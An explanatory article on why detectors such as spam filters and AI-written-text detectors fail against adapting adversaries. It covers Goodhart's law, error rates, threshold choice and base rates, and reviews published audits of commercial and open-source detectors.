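# How Over-Tuned Detectors Fail Against Adversaries: Goodhart's Law in Adversarial Classification

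## What a detector is and what it means to over-tune one

A detector is a program that gives every input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level, the threshold. Spam filters, antivirus scanners and tools that look for AI-written text or AI-generated images are detectors. The inputs a detector is meant to catch, such as spam, malware or machine-written essays, are its target class, and everything else counts as innocent.

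Unlike a program that reads postcodes, a detector judges inputs from some people who want it to get the answer wrong. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages until they get through. Researchers call this setting adversarial classification, and first modelled it as a game in 2004. They have repeatedly found that a detector can do better on its makers' tests and still be easy to beat. A detector is over-tuned when its makers have fitted it so closely to known examples of one class, or to one error rate, that the gains they measure no longer carry over to opponents who adapt.

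### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

SpamAssassin is a long-lived open-source spam filter. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, it checks each message against a set of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that apply, and declares the message spam if the total reaches a threshold. Scores can be negative, so some features count in a message's favour. The default threshold is 5.0. In the manual, Apache SpamAssassin calls that setting "quite aggressive" and advises internet providers to use something like 8.0 or 10.0.

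A filter like this can flag an innocent message (a false positive) or pass a spam message (a false negative). Testers measure its error rates by running it on mail that people have sorted by hand. The false positive rate is the share of innocent messages that the filter flags. The true positive rate is the share of spam that it flags. Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* gives an example in which a filter flags 2 of 1,500 innocent messages and misses 30 of 1,000 spam messages, for a false positive rate of 0.13% and a true positive rate of 97%.

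The two rates rise and fall together, because a lower threshold makes the filter catch more spam and also flag more innocent mail. The rates alone don't determine the best threshold, so people choose one based on which mistake they mind more. With email, they mind losing real messages more. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, a developer's page, describes a false positive as "a much more serious error" for most people. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, the developers at one point weighted the rules to produce roughly one false positive in 2,500 innocent messages.

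Figures like that depend on both the filter and the mail it is tested on. In the test results shipped with Apache SpamAssassin 4.0.2, at the same threshold of 5.0, the filter flags 2.75% of innocent mail, nearly seventy times the one-in-2,500 target, and misses 13.9% of the spam. The rules and the mail both differ, so the gap doesn't prove that the filter got worse, but it does suggest that an error rate means little without a description of the mail used to measure it.

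Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers also use a measure that doesn't, usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, define it for detectors of AI-written text as the probability that a detector ranks a machine-written text above a human one. In a toy spam example, two spam messages score 7 and 4 and two innocent ones score 5 and 1. The spam message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a spam message and an innocent one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

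AUROC is convenient, but it averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. Shill and Nandi therefore also report the true positive rate, the share of machine-written texts caught, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary human text. The two measures can move in opposite directions. After a paraphrasing program rewrote the machine-written texts, the AUROC of the Binoculars detector rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its true positive rate at that threshold fell from 74% to 68%.

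Scores also have a geometry. Describe each message by its features, say the presence or absence of each word, and every message becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The points whose score sits exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, with flagged messages on one side and passed ones on the other. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied two filters whose boundary is about as simple as a boundary can be: a flat surface, though in a space of almost 290,000 dimensions. One of them was naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Its score is

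$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and each word then adds or subtracts its own amount. A word that appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail adds log 8, or about 2.1, and a word with the percentages reversed subtracts the same amount. A spammer can therefore cancel the effect of the first word by adding the second to the message.

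### What changes when people respond

Nearly all training and testing of detectors assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls this the stationarity assumption. It lets the developer of a spam filter use the error rate on old mail to predict the error rate on new mail, but attackers break it just by choosing what to send.

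In an evasion attack, someone changes a target-class input so that the detector passes it while it still serves its purpose. The need to serve that purpose limits how much an attacker will change. Barreno and colleagues point out that a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less, so a spammer has reason to limit the disguise. But small changes can be enough. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users, set the false positive rate at 10%, and worked out how many words typical of legitimate mail a spammer would have to add. A spammer with public word lists and no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam past either one by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could probe the filter with test messages would need to add only 30.

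Adding random dictionary words, on the other hand, backfired. So much spam already contained random words that they had become weak evidence of spam. The training data included the spammers' response to the previous round of filters, so the filter was not learning from a fixed distribution of email.

Newer filters are vulnerable too. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes an experiment in which small edits to individual characters cut accuracy on a standard set of emails from 99% to 40%. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites work in which rewriting emails with language models substantially reduced the accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint.

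In a false-alarm attack, the attacker instead causes the detector to flag innocent inputs, either to block them or to exhaust the people who review alarms. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants a security system to treat a competitor's customers as intruders. If a spam filter keeps retraining on incoming mail, an attacker can send it spam full of ordinary words. The filter then starts to count those words as evidence of spam and filters out normal mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a poisoned filter with this bias.

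Shill and Nandi found that inserting invisible characters into human-written texts led one AI-text detector to flag 98% of them, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Barreno and colleagues had thought such false-alarm attacks were uncommon when the attacker could not influence the training data, and suspected that these attackers had easier ways to cause trouble. Their view now looks too optimistic for AI-text detectors.

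### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Both versions apply to detectors. Goodhart's own wording fits the score. Suppose messages with a certain word are usually spam. That pattern is a regularity, and blocking those messages is control. The regularity weakens once spammers drop the word. Strathern's wording fits the developer who chases a benchmark figure such as AUROC. The score and the benchmark figure are both proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing they care about.

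Goodhart has since applied the law to machine learning himself. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction rule to clean data and publishes it. The people it will score next want higher scores and can alter their own data at a cost. Each person alters a feature until any further change would cost more than it gains, so people manipulate the features with the largest weights most. If the cost grows with the square of the alteration, the distortion in the score grows with the square of the weight, because doubling a weight doubles both the amount of manipulation and the effect of each unit of it on the score.

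Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart:

1. Regressional failure: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A team that tries fifty spam filters and keeps the one with the best test result has partly kept the luckiest.
2. Extremal failure: the proxy tracked the goal in ordinary conditions and stops doing so in unusual ones. A filter trained on the wording of sales pitches has little to go on when the whole pitch is a picture.
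3. Causal failure: someone intervenes on the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Taking the word "Viagra" out of a spam message lowers its score and leaves it spam.
4. Adversarial failure: someone with different goals exploits the proxy. A spammer works out which words the filter treats as innocent and pads the message with them.

All of these occur in detectors, but causal and adversarial failures cause most of the damage, and they usually occur together. Suspicious words accompany spam without making it spam, so a spammer can remove them without changing what the message is, and has a reason to do so. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, reserve "causal" for interventions by the person relying on the proxy. They classify the spammer's edit as adversarial failure, which in their account works through the other three. Extremal failure covers inputs unlike the training data, whether they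 turn up by accident or an opponent looks for them.

Regressional failure is always present but comparatively mild, since the filter with the best test result is usually still a decent choice. Even without opponents, the harm from optimising a proxy varies considerably. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), it can depend on how the proxy's error relates to the goal and on how the proxy behaves at its extremes. That analysis excludes malicious players, so its milder cases give little reason to expect mild harm in a spam filter.

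### Three things people mean by over-tuning

The simplest kind of over-tuning is moving the threshold to favour one error rate. A filter that almost never flags innocent mail often misses more spam as a result. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that the spam filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd rarely raise false alarms but miss the majority of phishing emails. This is the pattern we would expect from a high threshold, though part of the explanation may be that phishing is designed to imitate legitimate mail. A higher threshold also means the attacker has to change less to get a message through. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a false positive rate of 5% instead of 10%, they found the filters more vulnerable to added words, presumably because the blocked spam was now closer to the threshold. This mistake is easy to find and undo, because an ordinary test measures both error rates and the threshold can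 be moved back. Moving it doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

Drawing the boundary tightly around known examples of one class is harder to notice. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) gives an example with a single measurement. Innocent inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 9, while target inputs have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4. If both classes are equally common, the most accurate rule flags only inputs between about 3.7 and 18.8. An input measuring 30 doesn't closely resemble either class, but the rule passes it because the innocent class is broader. This makes the innocent class the "sink class", the one that receives unusual inputs. Passing these inputs is the best choice for natural data, but it lets an opponent evade detection by pushing the measurement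 past 18.8.

Moving the threshold does not solve the problem, because widening the band enough to catch an input at 30 would raise the false positive rate from about 32% to about 80%. A routine test will not reveal the problem either, because the test examples come from the same known population as the training examples. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this sort of fit in one version of Polygraph, a system that learned virus signatures. That version required several features to appear together, so the attacker puts irrelevant features into every sample the system learns from, then leaves them out of the real attack. Fixing the problem requires changing the training examples or the choice of which class to model.

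The other mistake is to give some evidence too much weight. Lowd and Meek tested both naive Bayes and a maximum entropy filter, which learns its weights to separate the two classes directly. At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, but its weights were more extreme. On a scale where adding features with a total weight of −1 gets the median blocked message through, its most innocent-looking feature had a weight of −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. That feature alone could provide nearly two thirds of the change needed. Whether this made the filter easier to beat than naive Bayes depended on the attacker. Attackers who used public word lists without feedback from the filter found naive Bayes somewhat easier to beat, because they had to guess which words the maximum entropy filter weighted so heavily.

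Here a new threshold mostly changes how many words the spammer has to add. Limiting the weights addresses the cause more directly. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the penalty on large weights that statisticians already use against overfitting also reduces the distortion from manipulation, though only roughly.

"Sensitivity" usually means the true positive rate, but Al Makdah and colleagues use it for how fast accuracy changes when someone manipulates the data, so in their sense lower is better. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the most accurate boundary is never the least sensitive one, so some small shift in the boundary makes the detector harder to disrupt but less accurate. Accuracy is flat at its peak, so a small shift of this kind barely lowers it, while sensitivity falls roughly in proportion to the shift. Their proof covers only a single measurement with known distributions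 and small manipulations, which is far from the conditions a working spam filter faces. Still, it is a reason to be wary of tuning a detector for the last fraction of a percent of accuracy.

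## Choosing what the score measures

A developer who picks features by their results on existing data can end up with the detector that performs best before attackers respond and worst afterwards, because the most predictive features may also be the easiest for attackers to drop.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a detector measures two features of each input, a and b. Among innocent inputs they are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Known attacks have the same spread, but their means are 4 for a and 1 for b. Feature a is an artefact that attackers can easily remove, such as a trace that a bulk-mailing program leaves in its messages. Feature b is something the attack needs in order to work, such as pressure on the reader to click a link.

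The most accurate linear rule adds up the evidence from both features, as naive Bayes does with words. Each feature's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: how probable the measurement is among attacks, divided by how probable it is among innocent inputs. For these distributions, a contributes 4a − 8 and b contributes b − 0.5. If attacks and innocent inputs are equally common, the best rule flags an input when the total is above zero, which means

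$$4a + b > 8.5$$

The score 4a + b has a standard deviation of √17, or about 4.1. Its mean is 0 for innocent inputs and 17 for attacks, so the threshold is about 2.06 standard deviations from each mean. The rule catches 98% of attacks and flags 2% of innocent inputs.

When the attackers remove a, the mean score of an attack drops from 17 to 1, and the rule catches 3.4% of attacks, hardly more than the share of innocent inputs it flags. A rule that uses only b, with a threshold of 0.5, works equally well before and after this change.

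| | 4a + b above 8.5 | b above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, known attacks | 98% | 69% |
| True positive rate, a removed | 3.4% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 31% |
| AUROC, known attacks | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, a removed | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The score 4a + b does far better on any test using existing data. Once a is gone, though, it barely ranks attacks above innocent inputs, so changing the threshold can't help much.

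Still, b alone is a poor detector, because few people would accept 31% false positives. If the two kinds of error matter equally and the classes are the same size, 4a + b is better until about 61% of attackers have removed a. So the example doesn't show that developers should drop features that attackers can easily remove, but they do need to know how much of that 98% depends on those features.

### What detectors of AI-written text measure

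Developers usually build AI-text detectors by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model that has already learned the statistics of ordinary prose and training it further on texts labelled human or AI. They rarely choose features by hand, so the score measures whatever the model picks up in training. Smirnov (2026) concluded in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that this is mostly typicality, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model.

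The theoretical argument starts from the likelihood ratio. For a text x, an ideal detector would compute

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(x\mid \text{AI})}{p(x\mid \text{human})}$$

Suppose a polished stock sentence turns up in 8 of every million AI-written essays and in 8 of every million human ones. The ratio of the two frequencies is 1, so the sentence is no evidence either way. But some simple detectors score a text only by its probability under a reference language model. They use that probability as a proxy for the frequency in AI writing and ignore the frequency in human writing. The stock sentence is far more probable than most sentences, so it counts towards a verdict of AI, even though fluent, formal human prose is full of such sentences.

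To test this, Smirnov gradually restored the missing half. With the raw probability score, a random formal human text looked more machine-like than a random informal one 78% of the time. With the human half fully restored, this fell to 51%, about chance. Two published detectors that already make a similar correction, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, showed no bias against formal writing. However, the correction seems to make them worse at detecting AI text. In one comparison at equal false positive rates, Binoculars caught 16% of text from AI models that were new to the detectors, while a detector trained on labelled examples caught 97%.

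Fine-tuned detectors don't compute a probability this way, so the evidence for them has to be separate. A language model represents each text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space. In a model not trained for detection, Smirnov found that the direction from the average human text to the average AI text largely coincides with the direction in which text becomes more predictable. The fine-tuned detector's score then splits into an inherited part, which depends on the text's position along this direction, and a residual, which is everything else that fine-tuning added. On text from unfamiliar AI models, the inherited part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, the residual only 0.55 to 0.60, and the full detector about 0.84.

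The residual looks much like feature a, because it is useful on known data and nearly worthless once the source changes. In another experiment, Smirnov compared AI and human texts of equal internal typicality. This left the detector's AUROC at 0.99 on familiar material but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58 on unfamiliar AI models. The detector had clearly learned much more than typicality, but little of the rest carried over to unfamiliar models. Typicality is closer to feature b, though imperfectly, since someone evading a detector can change typicality too.

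Two experiments changed the texts. Language models have a setting called temperature, and raising it makes them choose unlikely words more often. When Smirnov raised it, 86 of 100 AI texts that a detector had previously caught passed as human. The detector's average score fell from 0.92 at low temperature to 0.07 at high temperature, although all the text was AI-written. At very high temperatures, text becomes strange enough that the detector flags it again. In the other experiment, lightly correcting the grammar in non-native speakers' essays, without changing the content, raised the detector's estimated probability of AI authorship by 0.15 to 0.21. The increase was about three times as large as for essays by writers who were already fluent. Edits to clean newspaper articles made almost no difference, so editing alone doesn't explain the rise.

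These experiments are more persuasive than the geometry, because "typicality" is a slightly loose name for what the detector measures. Matching AI and human texts on an outside language model's measure of predictability barely affected detection, which fell from 0.85 to 0.83. Detection collapsed only when the texts were matched on the detector's internal measure. Ordinary predictability is therefore a rough guide to that internal direction, and not a reliable way to predict how a detector will classify a text.

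### Why formal writers get flagged

A detector that measures typicality is most likely to wrongly flag people who write polished, conventional prose. One of Smirnov's detectors, built on the language model ELECTRA, gave the median formal essay by a native English speaker a 99.5% probability of being AI-written, but gave the median high-temperature AI text 10.5%. At its default threshold, it flagged 70% of the essays and about a third of a sample of *New York Times* articles. The publicly available detector chatgpt-detector-roberta flagged 56% of the formal essays at a threshold meant to produce 1% false positives.

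NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detection tools had flagged it. She says she wrote it all herself and has since changed her writing style. Smirnov estimates that a formal essay may have to become less typical than 76% of ordinary human writing to get under the threshold.

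The false positive rate depends heavily on the threshold. The ELECTRA detector flagged 40% of the formal essays at the 1% setting, but only 5.5% at a stricter threshold that still caught 90% of familiar AI text. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar AI models, it needed a threshold so low that it flagged 69% of formal human writing.

Smirnov then compared 56 deployed detectors on how well they handle unfamiliar AI models and how rarely they flag formal writers. Detectors that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85, and none did well on both. However, the comparison leaves out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures, which makes the correlation more negative. The finding that none did well on both also depends partly on the cut-off, which appears to be 0.5. The detector that came closest, fakespot, scored 0.995 on unfamiliar models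 and 0.4955 on fairness to formal writers.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the bias is the price of working on unfamiliar AI models and that no technique can remove it without losing that ability. Part of this is a theorem. Suppose a detector flags every text whose typicality is above some level, and call its true positive rate t. Let δ be the total variation distance between AI text and one group's writing, which is the largest gap between the shares of the two that any rule based on typicality could flag. Then

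$$\text{false positive rate for the group}\;\geq\; t-\delta$$

If δ is 0.3, catching 90% of AI text means flagging at least 60% of that group's work. The rule that uses b alone exactly meets this limit, with a δ of 0.38, a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%. Changing the threshold of a detector that uses only typicality can trade one error for the other but can't beat this limit.

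The inequality is correct, but it does not cover detectors that also use other signals. Whether any other signal still works when the AI model changes is an empirical question, and the case that none does rests on failed attempts to find one. Smirnov tried six families of fixes on three kinds of language model. One attempt penalised the detector during training for following typicality. Its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.995 on familiar data, but from 0.94 to 0.36 on text from other language models. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have thought the fix did almost no harm.

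Smirnov concedes that the general claim is not a theorem, and there are exceptions. A larger detector, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold. Moving the threshold cut this to 16% while the detector still caught 90% of AI text. Training on labelled examples of formal human writing also helped, reducing false positives on formal essays from 68% to 42% in one test. But reducing false positives for one group sometimes raised them for another, and an aggressive version of this training raised false positives on non-native writing to 80%. Developers who use this training need examples from every group whose writing they will judge.

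### A commercial detector with almost no false positives

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, got a much better result with different detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, drawn from novels, news articles, blogs, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four AI models then wrote counterparts of matching length and content. Jabarian and Imas ran all the passages through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one, which its makers built by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

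At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI text, depending on which model wrote it. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human passages, GPTZero flagged 0.7%, and the open-source detector flagged 95%.

A threshold of 0.5 means different things for different detectors, and even for the same detector across genres. Pangram best separated human from AI text at a threshold of about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that institutions start from a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they are prepared to accept. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold until its false positive rate on a relevant sample of human text is at or below the cap, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. A university that fears false accusations might choose a cap of 0.5%, while a website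 filtering fake reviews might accept a higher one. Pangram was the only detector that could meet a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

Setting a cap on false positives is a sensible way to buy a detector, because it makes the institution decide which kind of error it most wants to avoid before it sees any scores. But a sample this small can't show whether a detector meets a very strict cap. The study uses caps as low as 0.01%, but even zero false positives in 1,992 passages is compatible with a true rate of about 0.15%. Zero in the 192 résumés alone is compatible with a rate of about 1.5%.

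A bigger problem is that the cap holds only for writing like the sample. The detector that flagged 56% of formal essays did so at a setting that met a 1% cap on other human text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an open model from Pangram, with thresholds set for 1% false positives on benchmark text, flagged 4.5% of English-only control web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Some of those pages may have contained machine-made text, which would inflate the figures, but a gap that large is hard to ignore. An institution that judges several kinds of writer should check the cap separately for each.

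### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies mostly concern different detectors. Smirnov names none of the three commercial products, and the one detector in the Jabarian and Imas study that resembles the open ones behaves much as the typicality account predicts. On news and résumés, this open-source detector's AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.53, so it often ranked the human version as more machine-like. It did better on informal Amazon reviews, at 0.63 to 0.78. Its age may explain its poor results overall, but probably not why it did worst on formal genres.

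The texts also differ, since Jabarian and Imas had no student essays, but this matters less than it might seem because the results also differ on news articles. Pangram flagged none of the 300 news articles in their sample at the 0.5 threshold, while the ELECTRA detector flagged a third of its *New York Times* sample.

A newer audit, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), also fills the gap. It used real application essays for an American master's programme in public policy, including three years of essays from before ChatGPT was in general use. Applicants write carefully and formally to impress a reader, so detectors should be prone to mislabelling their essays. GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of the pre-ChatGPT essays AI-written, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%.

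Other tests also found few false positives. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 older passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. Even general-purpose chatbots may now be good enough as detectors, since *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds near-zero false positive rates for the strongest language models.

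Pangram's own claims go further. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures can't all describe one test set, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996. The company's headline figures need more explanation, but the independent audits are strong enough without them.

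Smirnov's broadest claim, that over-flagging formal writers is a structural property of AI-text detection, therefore looks wrong for the leading commercial products. The narrower claim, about open detectors applied to text from unfamiliar AI models, still stands. It is less clear how the commercial detectors avoid the problem. Vendors may train on far more kinds of human writing, which would fit with the improvement from labelled formal essays. Or they may retrain whenever a new AI model comes out, so their detectors seldom need to generalise to unfamiliar ones. An outsider could test the second explanation by running an old version of a detector on text from new models and on formal human essays, but none of these audits did so.

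### Which groups of writers are at risk

Concern about bias first focused on non-native speakers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time misclassified more than half of a set of essays written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test (recounted in *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025). That result is now a poor guide to the leading products. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, though Pangram acknowledges a slight rise in false positives on human text that has gone through Google Translate.

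Results for open detectors are mixed. At a threshold that caught 90% of familiar AI text, Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged 8% of formal native essays and about 0.1% of non-native ones. Basu and colleagues compared four open-source detectors across 41 groups and found that dialect and formality generally mattered more than sex or race. For one detector, Desklib, a combined accuracy measure was 0.91 for women and 0.92 for men, but it fell from 0.46 on standard English sentences to 0.14 on the same sentences in Gen Z slang. Desklib therefore did worse on informal writing, whereas the ELECTRA detector did worse on the formal essays. Basu and colleagues tested only single sentences and computed the measure on human text alone, where it is hard to interpret, so their numbers deserve little weight.

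### Machine wording and human authorship

Even a detector with no false positives may not measure what its users care about. A university, for example, usually wants to know who did the thinking, but a detector can only examine the wording, which is a proxy.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the rewrite, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The prompt allowed more than grammar fixes, so some rewrites may go beyond what a university would permit, but the ideas and results all came from the original authors.

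Pangram flagged 27% of the unedited recent abstracts in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Greater use of AI by the recent theologians is a likelier explanation than bias against formal prose, although nobody has checked. Karr and colleagues do connect higher scores with long words and academic vocabulary, but older theology abstracts presumably used much the same vocabulary, and Pangram flagged none of them.

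Users can make this problem better or worse by deciding which verdicts count. Pangram and GPTZero both have a "mixed" label for text that is partly AI-written. When Isley and colleagues counted only "AI" verdicts, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants from before ChatGPT, each of whom had submitted several essays. When they also counted "mixed" verdicts, it wrongly flagged 6% to 12%, depending on the year. A university that bans all AI help would want to count "mixed" verdicts, and would accuse many more innocent people.

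### What happens when writers respond

Jabarian and Imas also ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, one of several "humanizer" programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Before the rewriting, with thresholds fitted to each genre, GPTZero missed at most 7% of AI passages in any genre and Originality.ai at most 5%. Afterwards, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, Originality.ai missed no more than 21%, and Pangram still performed well. GPTZero and Originality.ai had looked about equally good on the original passages, but the signals GPTZero relied on were much easier to remove by rewriting.

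Pangram held up less well against a different humanizer, Undetectable AI. After Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through it, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4% of them. The researchers didn't check whether the rewriting preserved the scientific meaning, so some of those abstracts may have been useless to someone trying to cheat. Pangram says its newer version resists humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

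Simply imitating an author's style also evades detectors to some extent. Epoch AI gave AI models five passages by one author and asked them for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, although all three had caught nearly everything the same models wrote from a basic prompt. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with about a quarter of the imitations getting past Pangram and GPTZero.

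The results in the study by Karr and colleagues give writers an incentive to disguise their AI use rather than limit it. People who wrote an abstract themselves and had an AI polish it had a 38% to 80% chance of being flagged, depending on the detector and the period, compared with less than 4% for those who had an AI write the whole abstract and then ran it through the humanizer.

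## Setting the alarm threshold

The best threshold for a detector depends on how much each kind of error costs and how common attacks are.

### Costs and base rates

Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of inputs that are attacks. Let C_miss be the cost of passing an attack and C_false the cost of a false alarm. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, the average cost per input is

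$$\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}\,(1-\text{TPR})+(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false}}\,\text{FPR}$$

To make this as small as possible, consider each input x separately. Passing it costs C_miss times the probability that it is an attack. Flagging it costs C_false times the probability that it is innocent. The detector should flag x when the first amount is larger, which by Bayes' theorem happens when

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{attack})}{p(x\mid\text{innocent})}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

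The left side is the likelihood ratio and the right side is the threshold. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is 999/100, or about 10. The detector should therefore flag only inputs that are at least about ten times as probable among attacks as among innocent inputs.

Some detectors output the probability of an attack instead. Elkan (2001) shows in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best threshold is then C_false/(C_false + C_miss), or about 1% in this example. Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment even when it is most likely legitimate.

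That formula leaves out the base rate because a correct probability already includes it. But many developers train detectors on equal numbers of attacks and innocent inputs, so the resulting probabilities are correct only when half of all inputs are attacks. Elkan derives the correction, which in this case means multiplying the detector's odds by the true odds of an attack. If a detector trained this way reports 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, but only one input in 1,000 is an attack, the corrected probability is about 9%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a rule that adjusts for the base rate and the error costs together. Elkan also warns that naive Bayes tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when it ranks inputs well, so testing is a safer way to find its threshold.

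When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate screens a million inputs, again with one attack per thousand. It catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent inputs, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Its accuracy is 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.9% of a detector that never raises an alarm.

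We learn more from that comparison about accuracy as a measure than about the detector. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximising accuracy is the same as minimising total harm when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. This detector is worth running if a miss is worse than about 11 false alarms, as it surely is for malware. Yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences whose papers Flores and colleagues surveyed.

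Other popular measures also contain hidden assumptions about costs. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compares thresholds on simulated data where a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold that maximised F1, a measure that combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, cost 473.5 units per 1,000 cases, compared with 279.5 for a threshold chosen to minimise cost.

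The share of alarms that are real matters greatly to the people who investigate them. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the hypothetical example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that each affect ten records. Even if the detector caught every affected record, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave a third of its alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore such a system. He based this on studies of industrial control rooms because nobody had tested it in computer security.

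An ignored alarm also helps attackers. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. More than twenty years after Axelsson's paper, Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

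The harm each kind of error does depends on the use as well as the detector. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) contrasts news verification, where an editor may accept more false alarms so that fewer synthetic pictures escape review, with art attribution, where wrongly calling an artist's work machine-made may be the worse mistake. A policy cap on false positives expresses the same preference more crudely, but it is often easier to agree on than a weight for each kind of error.

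### What a lower threshold buys

Suppose a detector's score is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for innocent inputs and 3 for attacks. The table gives the error rates at three thresholds, before and after attackers lower all their scores by 1.

| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | True positive rate after attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 99% | 93% |
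| 1.5 | 7% | 93% | 69% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 37% |

The lowest threshold is the hardest to evade. A typical attack must lower its score by 2.5 points to get under it, compared with 0.67 points for the highest threshold. But the detector is no better at telling attacks from innocent inputs. The lowest threshold is harder to evade because it flags more inputs overall, including nearly a third of innocent ones. The people who sent those inputs are harmed by the false alarms whether or not anyone attacks.

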